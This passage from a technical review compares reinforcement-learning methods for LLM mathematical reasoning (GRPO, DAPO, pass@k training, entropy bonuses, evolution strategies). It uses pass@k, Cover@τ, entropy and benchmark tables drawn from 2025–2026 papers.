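Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, which counts only the problems a model solves with at least a chosen reliability τ. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that solves every problem in half of its attempts scores zero, while a model that solves half of the problems on every attempt scores 50%. Cover@τ also ranks popular training methods differently from pass@1 or pass@k at large $k$.

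In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as successful only if both its final answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after DAPO training, using another language model to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the base model could solve within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

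Rewarding correct final answers can improve reasoning because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses have valid reasoning, and 90% of those are correct, while only 10% of the flawed responses are. In a large group, GRPO gives the valid responses an average advantage of +1.46 and the flawed ones −0.36. But a flawed response with a correct answer still gets +1.69. When Wen and colleagues trained their own model with DAPO, it soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers came from flawed reasoning.

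Guessing can't explain all of the earlier result, though. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Base models also overtook trained ones on code, where a guess almost never passes every test. The most likely explanation is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability on AIME at very large $k$, but that some trained models do lose coverage.

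Longer training may lead to different results. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, although it too acknowledged a loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments may have covered too few subjects and stopped too soon. AceReason-Nemotron, a paper on another open model, reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts.

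*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, but finds a modest improvement in reasoning after sustained training. One test used 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, and its average success rate on them was 23.5%.

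These findings all come from particular open models, mostly with 32 billion parameters or fewer, that were trained mainly on mathematics or code, so they don't establish the limits of reinforcement learning in 2026.

### Raising accuracy by lowering entropy alone

The most direct evidence for a trade-off comes from training models without using correct answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for being certain, for example with negative average token entropy. Small Qwen base models improved on mathematics for roughly the first 20 steps. Most then declined, some to below their starting accuracy, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving.

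Lower entropy can raise single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) if a model's most likely answer is usually right. Suppose a model divides its probability between one right and one wrong answer on each of ten mathematics problems. The right answer has a probability of 0.6 on seven problems and 0.4 on the other three. Pass@1 is 54% and pass@8 is 99%. If the model always gave its most likely answer, both would be 70%, so pass@1 would rise by 16 points without the model learning any mathematics.

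Most of the early gain in the experiments came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument. Instruction-tuned models, which usually start with less entropy, gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that a model can gain accuracy by losing entropy, but only if it has enough entropy to lose, and usually only for a short time.

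### Can accuracy rise while entropy stays the same?

Jin and colleagues' adaptive entropy bonus kept entropy high with no apparent loss of accuracy. With the target set at the model's starting entropy, entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising without a further fall in entropy and ended above that of ordinary GRPO.

Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and benchmark scores for models trained only on mathematics. A positive correlation means that higher entropy tended to accompany better scores. Average accuracy over 64 samples estimates pass@1.

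| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

In mathematics, entropy had little consistent relationship with accuracy but correlated positively with pass@64 on every benchmark. The strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy in code is the clearest sign that more variety lowers single-attempt accuracy, although these models weren't being trained on code. They weren't being trained on instruction following either, and there the correlation was positive. Correlations like these can't separate the effect of entropy from the effects of the training settings that changed it.

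DARLING raised both pass@1 and pass@128 in mathematics. KL-Cov and REPO preserved entropy but raised accuracy in only some tests.

### Six methods at two scales

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published a comparison of six methods that holds more of the training setup fixed. At each model size, every method used the same 8,000 problems, optimiser and sampling settings. Two of the methods are new here. EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty, and GTPO limits the growth of entropy. The table shows greedy accuracy and pass@64 on MATH-500. It omits Clip-Cov's 7B scores because that run collapsed.

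| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | – | – |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The methods rank differently by entropy than by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but its final accuracy was only 2.8 points below GRPO's at 3B and 0.8 below at 7B. The gap in pass@64 was larger, at 7.4 points for 3B and 3.4 for 7B. At 3B, KL-Cov kept more entropy than Clip-Cov but was less accurate.

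A varied model can also be accurate. EP-GRPO kept the largest share of the original model's correct strategies at both sizes, and at 7B it beat GRPO on both measures in the table. But at 7B, DAPO kept fewer strategies than GRPO and was 5.4 points more accurate.

Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the full model. With 500 test problems, the standard error of an accuracy score is about two points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence against using entropy as a substitute for measuring accuracy, but weak evidence about which method is best.

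### Training directly for pass@k

Developers who want better results over several attempts can reward success across those attempts. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) first divided each problem's rollouts into groups of $k$. A group earned a reward of 1 if any of its responses was correct, and every response in it received the group's advantage.

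Their final version calculates the average over all possible groups, without having to form them. If $N_-$ of $N$ rollouts are wrong, the average group reward is

$$\bar R = 1-\binom{N_-}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\bar R)/\bar R}$. The wrong responses share an equal and opposite total. With eight rollouts and $k=4$, a correct response gets:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO advantage | Pass@4 advantage | Pass@4 as a share of GRPO |
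|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 | 38% |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.52 | 30% |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.12 | 12% |
| 6 | +0.58 | 0 | 0% |

The wrong responses' advantages shrink by the same factor. For each problem, pass@k training is therefore GRPO with a different weight, which is largest when few rollouts succeed and zero when fewer than $k$ fail. It doesn't measure whether the responses differ, but it can still preserve variety because it stops training on problems the policy solves fairly often and concentrates on the harder ones. Larger values of $k$ shrink the advantages and slow training, which Chen and colleagues corrected with a higher learning rate.

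They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, and also tried a stage of pass@k training followed by a stage of ordinary training:

| Training | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@k | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

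Chen and colleagues conclude that their method improves pass@k without harming pass@1, or single-attempt accuracy. That holds for the 7B model, whose pass@1 rose by five points over ordinary training, but the 32B model lost 0.7 points. A model that works with images and text also lost 0.7 points of pass@1 while gaining 1.1 points of pass@k. The added stage of ordinary training more than made up both losses.

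This two-stage recipe is the best evidence here that exploring first can improve accuracy later. However, the table includes no model with two stages of ordinary training, so extra training could account for some of the gain. In the last stage, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9% on cryptography puzzles but fell from 14.1% to 10.6% on sequential puzzles.

### Changing parameters instead of tokens

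Evolution strategies explore in a different way. The method makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies' responses. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that accompanied high scores:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $z_i$ is its standardised reward, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method needs no gradients.

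In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, using about the same amount of computation for each. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the harder DeepScaleR problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell shows average pass@1, then pass@32.

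| Model | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

GRPO had the highest pass@1 for every model, and evolution strategies had the highest pass@32. For Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies left pass@1 slightly below its starting level. In the run that Ba and colleagues tracked, GRPO reduced token entropy substantially, while evolution strategies left it largely unchanged.

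Their theoretical explanation is that different copies succeed on different problems. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one attempt from each succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two attempts from a model that succeeds half the time. But users get a single final model, not the noisy copies, and the proof that the advantage carries over to it requires extra conditions. A simpler possibility is that evolution strategies had made less progress on pass@1 and so lost less coverage. Comparing the two methods at checkpoints with equal pass@1 would help separate these explanations.

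Ba and colleagues also split the training between the two methods, using evolution strategies first and then GRPO. The DeepSeek model reached a pass@1 of 52.3%, nearly matching GRPO alone, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, higher than either method alone. Llama reached 46.7% and 76.5%, both slightly below GRPO alone.

### When the cost appears

The training problems help explain these differences. The three models trained on GSM8K could already solve 70% to 92% of its test problems on one attempt, and GRPO usually lowered their pass@32. On DeepScaleR's harder problems, GRPO raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 on average. When a model has little left to learn, the main way it can gain reward is by becoming more certain, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done late in Yue and colleagues' run.

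The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only choose among the strategies that model samples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards, or in either direction at random. Each direction suited a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning, the forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy, because neither improved on the type that its strategy didn't suit. The mixed model did much better because it started with both strategies and could learn which to use. Training narrowed its choice of strategy on each problem while raising its accuracy.

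Whether lost coverage matters also depends on the number of attempts. After 450 training steps, Yue and colleagues' model was 18 points better than the base model with one attempt and 5 points worse with 256. The base model's advantage is useful only to someone who can generate hundreds of attempts and reliably recognise a correct one.
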